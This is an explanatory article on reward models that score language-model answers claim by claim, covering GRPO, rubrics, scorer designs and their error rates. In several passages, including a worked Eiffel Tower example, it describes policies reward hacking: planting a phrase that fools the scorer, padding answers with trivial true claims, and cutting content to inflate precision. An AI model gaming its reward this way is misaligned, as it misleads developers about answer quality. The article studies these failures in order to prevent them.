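# Reward models that score a claim against a response, and how their rewards are gamed or misspecified

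## What it means to reward a model claim by claim

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that grades another language model's output so that training can push the output toward higher grades. Most reward models read a whole answer and return one number. A smaller group judges whether each relevant claim holds, taking one claim at a time along with the answer. A formula then combines the verdicts into the number used for training. Developers use these rewards when no simple test can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as with factual writing or compliance with a detailed safety policy.

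### The training loop

Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The model, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Assessment gives each response a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better responses more likely, and the loop repeats with the updated model. The policy needs no example answer to copy because it learns from differences in reward among its own responses.

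"Better" needs a yardstick. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model, the yardstick is the other responses to the same prompt:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the reward of one response, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and A is the response's advantage. Training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a stronger effect the further A is from zero.

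Suppose the prompt asks for a short description of the Eiffel Tower, and the reward is the share of a response's claims that are true. The policy writes four responses, which score 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The second response contains a false claim, but training still makes it more likely because its reward is above the group average. If the other three responses had all scored 1.0, the same response, still with a reward of 0.75, would have an advantage of −1.73.

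That −1.73 is larger in magnitude than any advantage in the first group, although the response's reward is only 0.19 below the new mean, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses earn the same reward. A later variant of GRPO drops the division for this reason, but learns less from hard prompts where only one response succeeds. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Larger groups make such ties less likely; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question.

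In its basic form, GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in it, even when the reward was scored claim by claim. In the response that earned +0.45, the false sentence is therefore reinforced as much as the true ones. The false claim becomes less likely only because, over many groups, responses that contain it tend to earn less than responses that leave it out. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that rewards each reasoning step separately, which comes closer to crediting each claim individually.

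Most training recipes also penalize the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy writes, of each response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the frozen copy. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the starting model gave a certain answer one time in a thousand and the policy now gives it one time in ten. The log of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6, so if β is 0.1 and the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, the answer loses 0.46. In the Eiffel Tower example, that nearly cancels the credit for two true claims out of four. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and put the term in the training loss rather than in the reward. The penalty depends only on how far the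 policy has moved, so it is the same for a shift toward accurate answers as for an equally large shift toward answers that the grader wrongly scores highly.

### From one score to many verdicts

An ordinary reward model is a function r(prompt, response). In the standard recipe Lambert describes, people compare pairs of responses, and the model learns scores whose difference predicts which response a person will prefer. Only the differences matter, because adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. If such a model gives the Eiffel Tower answer 2.3, nobody can tell from the number whether the answer got a date wrong, left out the height, or had a tone that raters disliked.

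Mathematics and programming allow a cruder and more transparent reward, 1 if the result is correct and 0 if not. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a single right-or-wrong reward is too coarse because a response may meet some requirements and miss others. If the four responses above earn 1 only when every claim is true, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the rest. The response with one error then gets the same advantage as the response with three. If all four had contained an error, every advantage would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

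A claim-level scorer is a function V(prompt, response, claim) that returns 0 or 1. What the score measures depends on how the claim relates to the response.

The response may make the claim itself, in which case V must decide whether the claim is true, normally by checking it against some evidence. Or the claim may come from a list, written beforehand, of claims the response ought to contain. Its truth is then already settled, and V only has to decide whether the response states it. The claim may also describe the response, such as "the answer is under fifty words" or "the answer contains a short apology". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) calls this kind of statement a proposition. The policy can also make claims about its own response, for instance that it is 90 percent sure of its answer.

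When writing instructions for a scorer, it is easy to confuse whether a claim is true with whether the response contains it, and the results can be contradictory. For example, if a response asserts that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in the world today, the verdict is 0 when the scorer is asked whether the claim is true and 1 when it is asked whether the response contains the claim.

Scorers also differ in how they are built and what they return. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses fixed parsing rules to extract claims from a structured reasoning trace, then checks them with rule lookups, numerical comparisons or a solver, without a language model as judge. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a model that returns a probability for each pair of claim and evidence, and the policy is the model that learns to split text into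 claims. A score of 0 or 1 is enough to explain the principles.

### The Eiffel Tower example

Here is one short answer in full, invented for the purpose:

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company finished building it in 1889, and it is the tallest structure in the world."

It makes four claims, and the last is false. Before training, someone also listed five facts that a good short answer should include.

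| Claim | Does the answer make it? | Is it on the required list? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its completion came in 1889 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eiffel's company built it | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is the tallest structure in the world today | Yes | No | No |
| It is about 330 metres tall | No | Yes | Yes |
| It consists of wrought iron | No | Yes | Yes |
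| It went up for a world's fair | No | Yes | Yes |

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports, here three out of four, or 0.75. Coverage is the share of the required claims that the answer contains, here two out of five, or 0.4. The fact about Eiffel's company raises precision but doesn't change coverage, because it isn't on the list of required claims. The false claim lowers precision and doesn't change coverage either. A developer's choice to train on precision, coverage or a mixture of the two therefore affects what sort of answer the policy will drift toward.

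The extra detail requires more scoring. This answer needs nine verdicts, four on the claims it makes and five on the claims it should contain. With 64 responses per prompt, and assuming similar answers, that comes to 576 verdicts, where an ordinary reward model would produce 64 scores. Scoring several claims in one call reduces the number of calls, but any of the nine verdicts per answer can still be wrong.

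### Origins

The approach dates from 2022, and two early versions came from DeepMind. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., March 2022) presented GopherCite, which answers a question with a claim and a verbatim quote from a web page to support it. Its reward model learned mainly to predict which of two answers people preferred, and secondarily whether the whole response was plausible and supported by its quote. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., September 2022) presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent with 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and a classifier that takes a dialogue and one rule and returns the probability that the agent broke the rule. This classifier is already a scorer in the sense used here, with the rule in place of the claim. During training, the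 mean rule score and an ordinary preference score were rescaled separately and combined. Training on preference alone made people like the responses more but also made rule-breaking more common, while adding the rule scores reduced violations. People trying to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. After 2023, researchers began using scores designed to check claims in finished text as training rewards. By Lambert's account, rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt, spread through training in late 2024 and 2025.

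### How such a reward goes wrong

The proxy reward is the number that training pushes up. The reference reward is a more trusted measure of what the developer wants, and it is not used in training. For the Eiffel Tower answer, the proxy is precision as the scorer measures it, and the reference is the grade given by a careful person who checks the facts and considers whether the answer would help a reader.

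A false positive is a verdict that credits something it should reject. If the scorer accepts the claim about the tallest structure, measured precision rises from 0.75 to 1.0. A false negative is a verdict that rejects something it should credit. If the scorer rejects the true claim about Eiffel's company, measured precision falls to 0.5. Strict instructions can regularly cause false negatives. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a scorer prompt that supplies a Wikipedia text and instructs the model to mark a claim as unsupported if the text contradicts it or lacks its specific details. Given a passage that never names the builder, a scorer following those instructions would reject the true claim about Eiffel's company. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, define both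 errors for whole responses, where a single mistake flips the entire reward. When claims are scored separately, one mistake changes this answer's precision by only 0.25, but the scorer has more chances to make one.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal, or at its expense. Suppose the scorer tends to accept any claim that opens with "Official records confirm that". Eventually the policy puts those words before a false claim. The response scores above its group's average, so its advantage is positive and the phrase becomes more common in the next round. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If the scorer instead got one claim in twenty wrong at random, whatever the wording, the policy would have no trigger to learn.

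A reward is misspecified when it omits or misstates what the developer wants, even if every verdict is correct. Precision alone is a misspecified reward for this task. The answer "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has a precision of 1.0 but a coverage of 0.2. An answer can also keep the false claim and raise its precision to 0.9 by adding six true claims that nobody needs, such as that the tower is in France, that it is in Europe, and that visitors can see it. A policy that learns either habit is hacking the reward, and a more accurate scorer would not prevent it.

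Whether a scoring error is a wrong verdict or a misspecified reward depends on what the scorer was meant to judge. Raters found the answers from GopherCite's best version plausible and supported on 80 percent of a set of short factual questions. Yet Menick and colleagues saw no improvement in truthfulness on a test built around common misconceptions, because a quote can support a false claim, for instance when it comes from a page describing a fictional world. If the scorer was meant to judge whether the quote supports the claim, its verdict in such a case is correct, and the mistake was to reward support when the goal was truth.

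Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still improves the reference reward. Early in a run, the policy might learn to drop the claim about the tallest structure, which raises both measured precision and the careful reader's mark. Later, because each additional fact could be wrong and lower precision, it might learn to shorten its answers toward the single safe sentence about Paris. Precision then rises to 1.0 while the reader's mark falls. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. The policy here would get just as high a precision on prompts about other monuments, and a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

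## Choosing which claims to score

A scorer scores only the claims it is given, so before building one, a developer has to decide where the claims will come from. The main options are to extract them from the response or write them in advance.

### Claims taken from the response

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that much later work builds on, originally as a way to measure finished text. They asked three commercial language models for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators discarded the irrelevant facts and checked the rest against English Wikipedia. The score of a response y is its precision:

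f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ s(a)

Here A is the list of atomic facts in y, and s(a) is 1 if the knowledge source supports fact a and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average of f over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 percent. Min and colleagues scored atomic facts instead of whole sentences because about 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

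Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, far too much for a training run. The automated version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, prompts a language model with the passages, the fact, and the question "True or False?", and uses its answer as the verdict.

The formula assumes that the source settles each fact beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but an essay on whether Paris should have torn down the Eiffel Tower would not.

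*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scores responses that mix verifiable claims with advice, opinion or fiction. Its extractor goes through a response sentence by sentence and keeps only the verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it. Its input includes up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that the extractor can replace "it" with "the Eiffel Tower" and each claim makes sense alone. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a language model judges the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VERISCORE as its primary metric, run with GPT-5.

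It is hard to decide how finely to split a response into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, a rival pipeline, had turned one remark about a museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the praise is false, the response still gets two out of four. Splitting can also lose part of a claim. One response said that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. He could have won the championship and had the reputation without the win strengthening it, so checking those two facts separately would not verify the claim.

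The best claim size also depends on the scorer. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compared prompts on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with the same scorer judging the results. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per input on average, and the final verdicts scored 65.5 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported text equal weight. VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims, and the verdicts scored 69.8. A third method produced only 1.7 claims and scored about 65.9, though it used different models.

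### What to check them against

No scorer can check a claim against the world directly. Web search is the nearest substitute, but it often can't settle whether a claim is true. When Song and colleagues gave human annotators 320 claims with their search results, the annotators found 55 percent supported, under 3 percent contradicted and 42 percent inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. Used as a reward, it would score a true but obscure fact the same as an invented one, which would encourage the policy to stick to facts found in encyclopedias.

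A fixed corpus such as Wikipedia makes verdicts easier to repeat, because the evidence doesn't change during a training run. But it can also omit facts, so a claim it doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, a search-based system. In 23 percent of them, annotators rejected the fact after reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention it. Another 10 percent were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page.

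The third option is to check the response against the documents that the policy itself retrieved. This takes few resources, and it is the right test if the task is to summarize those documents faithfully. It is weaker for a general question, because the policy chooses the evidence it is checked against. In an early example, GopherCite supported false claims with quotes. There is little direct evidence on how this option works as a training reward. The closest measurement comes from Min and colleagues, who found that Perplexity attached citations to 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported ones. The presence of a citation therefore did not indicate accuracy, although a scorer that read the cited page might still have caught some of the errors.

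### Claims written in advance

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, from 2024, grew out of a problem with instructions to human raters. In one experiment, some raters favored responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues broke their safety policy into true-or-false propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "the completion contains a statement of inability to comply". Rules then rank combinations of propositions for each type of request. If the model should refuse, a plain refusal is ideal, a judgmental one is less good, and complying is unacceptable. If the request is harmless, refusing is unacceptable, so the same proposition can count for or against a response.

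A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues add a weighted sum of these estimates to an ordinary reward model's score, with the weights fitted to example rankings. They chose small propositions because, in their experience, models judged specific questions more accurately than a whole policy. The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

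Propositions about apologies and refusals can serve thousands of prompts, but a medical question needs its own list of criteria, called a rubric. The usual reference point is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used similar rubrics for training. A language model wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. Training on these prompt-specific lists produced a better policy than training on four generic criteria applied to every prompt, one of which asked for a concise response.

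*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up to about 110,000 prompts. Its prompts in medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each. Some developers also revise the rubric during training.

### What each direction misses

Three of the four claims in the earlier Eiffel Tower answer were true, so its precision was 0.75. It contained two of the five required facts, so its coverage was 0.4. Here are two ways to revise it.

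The first revision only deletes the claim about the tallest structure, which raises precision to 1.0. The reader still doesn't learn how tall the tower is, what it is made of or why it was built. Precision doesn't measure these omissions because the scorer only checks claims that are in the answer. Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession.

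The second revision keeps the false claim and adds the three missing facts, which raises coverage to 1.0. Coverage would stay at 1.0 if the answer also said that Napoleon ordered the tower and that it is made of gold, because neither statement is on the list, but precision would fall to 6/9, or 0.67.

VeriScore partly guards against short answers by combining precision with a count of supported claims, up to a target K, the median count for that kind of prompt. But it weights all supported claims equally, so saying that a tower is in Europe counts as much as giving its height. A rubric can partly guard against false additions by listing them as faults, but it covers only those its writer thought of.

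### Writing a claim that a scorer can judge

A scorer's reliability depends largely on how the claim is worded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which the scorer used for training credited a criterion and three stronger models all rejected it. In 36.0 percent of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6 percent, the scorer treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. In the remaining 29.4 percent, it gave credit for a related idea or for just being on the right topic.

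This invented criterion invites all three mistakes:

"The answer accurately covers the tower's construction and dimensions, including when and why it went up, and avoids outdated claims."

The example answer gives the year and nothing else that the criterion asks for. It also repeats a claim that stopped being true decades ago. A lenient scorer could pass it and a strict one could fail it, and neither verdict would show what was wrong. Four separate criteria do better:

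| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on the example answer |
|---|---|---|
| States that construction finished in 1889 | +2 | 1 |
| States that the tower went up for a world's fair | +1 | 0 |
| Gives a height between 320 and 340 metres, or the same in feet | +2 | 0 |
| States that the tower is the tallest structure in the world today | −3 | 1 |

Each row makes one assertion. The criteria use "states" and "gives" because "shows awareness of" could lead the scorer to infer things the response doesn't say. The height criterion includes the expected value because a wrong answer, such as 100 metres, would pass "mentions the height".

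Generated rubrics often leave out the expected value. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared rubrics from several generators with experts' rubrics on financial research questions. The baseline generators covered 47 to 95 percent of the experts' criteria when the expected value didn't have to match. When it did, the best baseline covered only 32.5 to 46.4 percent, depending on the benchmark, and the paper's own expert-guided method covered 40.7 to 80.8 percent.

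A criterion can also be too specific. One medical rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* makes it essential to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, the dose in the reference answer. A response that justified a different dose on good clinical grounds would lose the point.

It is easy to get the sign wrong when using negative weights. A chemistry rubric from the same paper gives a weight of −1 to an item which says that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake about solubility. Read literally, this item takes a point away from an answer that avoids the mistake. To prevent this, the criterion can either describe the fault and carry a negative weight, as in the last row of the table, or describe avoiding the fault and carry a positive weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they used the second form in their experiments.

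It is less clear whether penalties help at all. Li and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 66.2 with positive criteria only and 63.2 with penalties added. They attribute the drop to scorers being bad at judging negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got a score of 37.2 with or without the pitfalls, and suspect that models are poor at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. In both cases, a model wrote the penalties. But a rubric without penalties can't mark down the tallest-structure claim, and it will tend to reward adding content more than getting it right.

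### Who writes the claims

Having experts write the claims is the obvious approach, but it is slow. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, so that no particular answer would shape the list. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping what they agreed on. Models were tested on picking the better response in each of 1,147 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 56.4 percent of the time with no rubric, 58.0 percent with one it wrote itself and 85.3 percent with the human one. Six other models also gained between 22 and 28 points from switching to human rubrics. The pairs were deliberately hard, and many were chosen because the worse response looked better, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday prompts.

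The bad rubrics were often wrong about what the user needed. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked only the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that made up a 3 percent rate and rejected the one that asked.

A reference answer gives a model writer something to work from. The most direct evidence that this matters for training comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

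| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall grade by comparison with a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |

The policy trained with the rubric written without a reference answer did 3.9 points worse than the policy trained with the rubric written with one. It did only slightly better than the policy trained with a reward that compared each response directly with the reference, without a rubric.

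The size of that gap is uncertain. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics that scored 35.9. When Gunjal and colleagues had several other models write rubrics without reference answers, the scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2. GPT-4o's rubrics scored highest, so a better writer partly made up for the missing reference answers. They report no error bars, and a similar setup elsewhere in the paper, also using o3-mini with reference answers, scored 37.2. Given this variation, the 1.1-point difference between the physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is too small to show that models write better rubrics than doctors.

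*RubricHub* offers similar evidence from a larger model. Showing the rubric writer a reference response, along with written principles for good criteria, raised the HealthBench score from 60.9 to 63.8. Li and colleagues added both at once, so the response's contribution is unknown. Merging rubrics from several models raised the score to 65.0, and adding harder criteria drawn from the best responses raised it to 66.2.

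When no reference answer exists, a model can synthesize one and write yes-or-no criteria from it, as in *Compute as Teacher* (2025), but any error in the synthesized answer can then become a requirement. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) starts from preferences instead. A reasoning model explains why one response in each of 256 pairs is better, extracts rules from its explanations and merges the duplicates. These rules are general, so they can't supply the facts that a particular question calls for.

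More recent work casts doubt on how much the choice of model matters and how far experts can be trusted. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026) found few significant differences in quality between current generators. It also found that expert rubrics scored a physician's answer above a deliberately degraded response only about 60 percent of the time, where chance would be 50. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt physicians' answers as a gold standard, but the rubrics may also have failed to detect the degradation. A developer can run the same check before training by degrading some good answers in known ways and seeing whether the rubric scores them lower.

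## Building the scorer and measuring its errors

After choosing the claims, a developer needs a scorer to judge them against each response. The scorer can be anything from a few lines of code to a language model that writes a page of reasoning before each verdict, and different kinds of scorer tend to make different mistakes.

### Kinds of scorer

| Kind | Input | Output | Training data and loss | Cost | Usual error |
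|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Extracted answer and expected value | 0 or 1 | None | Fraction of a second on an ordinary processor | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Entailment classifier | Claim and document | Probability of support | Labeled claim-document pairs; cross-entropy | One pass through a model, no writing | Depends on the cutoff; can accept partly supported claims |
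| Score model | Prompt and response | A number | Pairs with a preferred response; Bradley-Terry loss | One pass through a model, no writing | Depends on the cutoff |
| Prompted judge | Instructions, response and claims | Written verdicts | None | Text from a large model | Accepts too much |
| Trained reasoning judge | Claim, plus response or evidence | Reasoning, then a verdict | Labeled examples with written reasoning; next-word loss, sometimes then reinforcement learning | Up to thousands of words from a smaller model | Accepts too much, especially once a policy trains against it |

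A rule-based check compares an answer with a known value. The checker in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a project that trained models on mathematics and code, extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference answer. It checks 1,024 answers in about 3.9 seconds using 64 parallel processes. When such checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are almost always right. But Gupta and Joshi report that the checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics, and 35 to 58 percent in general science. For example, a rule that looks for "330 m" would reject "three hundred and thirty metres". Rules can also accept wrong answers when they test something easier than the real requirement. A rule that looks for the number 330 anywhere would accept "the tower is not 330 metres tall".

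An entailment classifier estimates the probability p that a document supports a claim. Developers train it on labeled document-claim pairs, usually with a loss of −log p if the label is "supported" and −log(1 − p) if it isn't. The loss is largest for confident mistakes. For example, when the classifier assigns 0.94 to the claim that the tower is made of wrought iron, the loss is 0.06 if the document supports the claim and 2.8 if it doesn't. To get a yes-or-no verdict, the developer picks a cutoff for p. A higher cutoff means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

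A score model is the ordinary kind of reward model, which learns from pairs of responses. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, give the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is 0.73. The loss is −log P, so it is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A. A developer could turn such a model into a claim-level scorer by training it on pairs in which only one response meets the criterion. The scorer would also need a cutoff, and a badly placed cutoff can cause many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

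A prompted judge needs instructions but no training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a template that puts all of a prompt's criteria into one call, and the model returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each. Under the template's rules, the model must return false unless every part of a criterion is met, but a single example is enough if the criterion contains "such as". Judging each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so combining them seems to lose little.

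Scoring still takes considerable compute. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter judge to score responses to 130,000 instructions. The judge scored each checklist item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the pipeline averaged the scores. This took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Five scores per item took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the trained policies did less well on difficult constraints. Prompted judges usually err by accepting responses they should reject, and some even accept a response that consists of a single colon. On one set of mathematics problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, a judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones.

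### FenCE, a scorer that writes critiques

A trained reasoning judge learns to explain its verdicts as well as give them. An example is FenCE, from *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It reads one claim and a document, writes a critique, and then labels the claim supported, contradictory or unverified.

Public datasets already had human labels for many such claims, but no explanations. Xie and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a critique and a label for each example, and kept the example only if the label matched the human one. This gave them critiques for 77.2 percent of the examples. They also searched the web, Wikipedia and a database of facts for additional documents, so that the scorer would learn from more varied evidence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the critique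 and label, using this loss:

−log P(critique, label | claim, document)

Xie and colleagues tested the scorer by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of supported claims it credits and unsupported claims it rejects. The starting model scored 66.4. Training on labels alone raised this to 71.8, adding critiques raised it to 73.7, and adding the extra documents raised it to 74.7. Some of the gain from critiques may come from dropping the examples on which the labels disagreed. Xie and colleagues point out that some datasets mark a claim as factual when the document supports only part of it, and that this filtering removed many such examples.

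MiniCheck-FT5, a classifier that writes no critique, also scored 74.7, so explanations aren't necessary for accuracy at this level. But they help with fixing errors. Xie and colleagues used the critiques to correct false claims in a policy's responses, or had the policy delete a claim if the policy seemed to lack knowledge of the subject. They then trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring responses. The share of correct facts in its biographies rose from 51.0 to 65.4 percent, and the number of correct facts per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, so the policy didn't improve its precision just by writing less.

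### A full build: checking evidence across sources

FenCE checks whether a document supports a claim, but several documents can repeat the same mistake. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a scorer for this problem in search agents, which are models that look things up online and answer with citations. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. In 33.2 percent of them, the citations led to several pages that all drew on the same original source.

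Their scorer reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and then works through up to six questions. It stops at the first failure, which sets the reward:

| Question | Reward if the answer fails here |
|---|---|
| Does a core claim cite a real, relevant document? | 0 |
| Do at least two cited documents support it? | 0.17 |
| Do they come from at least two independent origins? | 0.33 |
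| If the documents conflict, does the answer acknowledge it? | 0.50 |
| Does the answer avoid overstating an agreement, or say which source is on which side of a conflict? | 0.67 |
| In a conflict, does it sensibly weigh the sources' authority, date and consistency? | 0.83 |

An answer that passes every question it reaches earns 1. Suppose an answer says the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 and cites three travel sites that copied the same press release. It fails the third question and earns 0.33, even though the date is correct. The scorer measures how well the answer uses its evidence, and Zhao and colleagues say it needs a separate check of correctness.

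Real answers rarely got far enough to provide examples for the later questions, and only two of the 256 failed the last one. Zhao and colleagues therefore took real questions and documents, added documents where needed, for example to create a conflict, and rewrote the answer to fail at a chosen point. This let them know the intended label in advance, but a scorer could have learned to spot the added documents instead of judging the evidence. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5 percent of the added documents with no false alarms. To prevent this, they matched the formatting to the surrounding documents, put the additions in random positions, and added the same number to every example, using irrelevant documents as filler.

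In the supervised stage, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to reproduce reasoning and verdicts written by the larger Qwen3-32B. The 4,607 constructed examples contained 17,477 verdicts, one for each question reached, and Qwen3-32B wrote reasoning and its own verdict for each question. The researchers discarded 2,561 of these outputs because the verdict was wrong and a few more for formatting or length, which left 14,876.

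The reinforcement stage trained the scorer itself as the policy. The scorer made eight attempts at each verdict and earned +1 for a correct one, less for a wrong one, and −1 for one the program couldn't read. The training set had 488 examples of each possible verdict on each question, because the rarer verdicts would otherwise have had little influence. This stage ran for 400 steps and took about 29 hours on 32 H20 GPUs.

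The benchmark has 1,160 examples, which human experts approved after other models had checked them. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right label on 38.3 percent. The supervised stage alone raised this to 54.7 percent, reinforcement learning alone to 73.5 percent, and both together to 83.88 percent. The same recipe on a model twice the size did no better, at 83.3 percent. The best untrained model, with 320 billion parameters, scored 86.6 percent but wrote more than six times as much text per judgment. The extra text matters in training because a 200-step run needed around 300,000 calls to the scorer.

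That run trained Qwen3-8B to write better answers from a fixed set of retrieved documents. An independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then applied the same six questions to 512 answers from before and after training. On a scale of 1 to 7, the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1 to 40.2 percent.

Much of this improvement came from learning to cite at all. The number of answers that failed the first question fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that passed the first two questions, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, although that group also grew from 284 answers to 488, so the two averages cover different answers. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't entirely independent, because it had also screened the constructed benchmark examples. The result shows that the policy learned more than the quirks of one small scorer, but nobody measured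 whether the answers became more accurate or more useful.

### Measuring errors

To measure a scorer's errors, a developer needs trusted verdicts on a sample of claims. The false positive rate is the fraction of claims deserving rejection that the scorer credits. The false negative rate is the fraction of claims deserving credit that the scorer rejects. Published tables sometimes divide by other totals.

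Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared possible scorers with the majority vote of three stronger models. The scorers judged answers that a small Qwen model wrote to 1,000 medical prompts. The study's "FP%" and "FN%" columns are shares of all verdicts, since in every row they and agreement add up to 100, apart from rounding. Converting them into false positive and false negative rates requires knowing what share of the criteria the answers really met. The last two columns below assume 27.6 percent, the share of criteria asking for some content that the untrained policy satisfied in another part of the study.

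| Scorer | Agreement | False positives, share of all verdicts | False negatives, share of all verdicts | False positive rate (assumed) | False negative rate (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
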